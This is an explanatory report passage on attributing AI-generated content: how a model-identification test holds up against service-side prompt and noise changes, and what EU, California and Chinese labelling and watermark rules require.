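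A service can try to hide its model by altering the prompts it receives or how it processes them. Huang and colleagues tried four such changes on Stable Diffusion 1.4. The CLIP score in the table measures how well the pictures fit the prompt.

| Change by the service | p-value | CLIP score | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9 × 10⁻²¹ | 31.4 | 1.7 s |
| Language model rewrites the prompt | 1 × 10⁻¹⁵ | 31.8 | 2.6 s |
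| Random tokens in the prompt | 7 × 10⁻¹⁶ | 29.0 | 1.8 s |
| Adjusted numerical form of the prompt | 2 × 10⁻⁶ | 28.2 | 2.5 s |
| Adjusted starting noise | 2 × 10⁻⁶ | 30.3 | 3.4 s |

The test still identified the model every time, but by a narrower margin than the p-values suggest. Each of the last two changes removed about two-thirds of the excess similarity, and removing about three-quarters would have prevented identification (own calculation from the published p-values). Both techniques come from research on stopping models from reproducing their training pictures, so a provider might adopt them for that reason alone.

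It is also unclear how well the test works on current commercial models. Their developers often remove duplicate training pictures, which leaves fewer suitable prompts. Huang and colleagues tested the newer Stable Diffusion 3 only with a version of the test in which the verifier controls the model and feeds it specially calculated numbers instead of words. When they tried to turn such numbers back into text prompts, the test no longer reached its threshold. They argue that a few natural prompts will remain even in newer models, and that four are enough, but they did not test this.

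The test does not use the suspect picture. It can show that a website runs a certain model, but not that a picture found on social media came from that website. Thousands of people may have downloaded the same model, and any of them could have made the picture. Querying a model is therefore useful for settling disputes over stolen models, or for auditing whether a provider has switched to another one. To trace a single picture, an investigator still needs a fingerprint, a watermark, metadata or the provider's records.

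### What the law requires in December 2026

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has required providers to mark generated audio, images, video and text in a machine-readable form. Systems already on the market had until 2 December to comply, according to the European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*. Faegre Drinker's *EU AI Act Commission Confirms Transparency Code of Practice as Adequate* attributes the extra time to the Digital Omnibus on AI (*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*) and gives the maximum fine as €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

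The marking must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable, as far as this is technically feasible. The blog Ravinote (2026), summarizing the draft guidelines of May 2026, explains "robust" as able to withstand both alterations and deliberate attacks. The Commission approved the final text on 20 July, but the guidelines apply only after formal adoption in all EU languages (European Commission, *Approval of the content of the draft Communication from the Commission*, 2026).

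The code of practice, published on 10 June, is voluntary, but providers can use it to show that they comply. It generally combines several kinds of marking because, as Slaughter and May's *Transparency of AI-generated content* explains, no single technique is enough. Signatories add signed metadata and an imperceptible watermark that PLMJ describes as difficult to remove. Free-form text cannot hold metadata, so it needs just the watermark, and Freshfields reports that the code requires this only above 200 tokens. At 200 tokens, a SynthID-Text detector that allows very few false alarms still misses many watermarks.

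Reed Smith's *Transparency obligations for AI-generated content* lists outputs that the final guidelines exempt from marking, including translations, source code and short outputs. These are largely the outputs in which text watermarks work worst.

Article 50 requires a mark showing that content is artificial, but does not require the mark to name the model. It therefore supports detection more directly than attribution, although a signature in the metadata does identify the signer. It applies to the companies that provide AI systems and to those that use them to publish certain content. It contains no general ban on removing a mark.

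The *California AI Transparency Act* requires more information about the source but covers fewer kinds of output, applying to images, video and audio but not text. Its first requirements took effect on 2 August 2026 for services with more than one million monthly users, according to Morgan Lewis' *New California AI Disclosure Rules Become Operative* (2026). The hidden disclosure must convey the provider's name, the system and its version, the time of creation and a unique identifier, as far as is feasible and reasonable (Mayer Brown, 2025).

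The Act also requires the disclosure to be "permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove", again as far as technically feasible. Ordinary metadata alone would hardly meet that standard, since a screenshot does not preserve it. A watermark could come closer, but it would need room for all the required information or for a reference to a record that contains it (own inference).

Providers must also offer a public detection tool. According to TechInformed's *California AI Transparency Act becomes operative*, the tool only has to recognise the provider's own content, so an investigator may have to try several. From 1 January 2027, platforms that host AI models for others must not knowingly offer a system that does not add the disclosures. This extends the duty towards open models, whose users could otherwise avoid a provider's marking.

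The Cyberspace Administration of China's *Methods for Identifying Synthetic Content Generated by Artificial Intelligence* (2025) have applied to text, images, audio, video and virtual scenes since 1 September 2025. Providers must put the service's name or code and a content number in the file's metadata, and many outputs also need a visible or audible label. A user can ask for a copy without the visible label if they accept responsibility for labelling it, and the provider must then keep a log for at least six months.

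The Chinese rules encourage watermarks but do not require them, and they set no standard for how much editing a label must survive. Geopolitechs' *CAC Tech Bureau Head on China’s AI-Generated Content Labeling Rules* reports that the regulator chose visible labels and metadata partly to suit the platforms' abilities and costs. Platforms must check uploaded files for the metadata. If a file has none but the platform detects other signs of AI, it must label the content as suspected AI output.

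These rules forbid any person or organisation to maliciously delete, alter, forge or hide a label, or to supply others with tools or services for doing so. The Cyberspace Administration of China does not define "malicious" in the text, so it is unclear how the ban applies to a writer who deletes a content number to protect their privacy. The ban also does not make the metadata any harder to strip, and to enforce it, an authority first has to show that the file once had a label.
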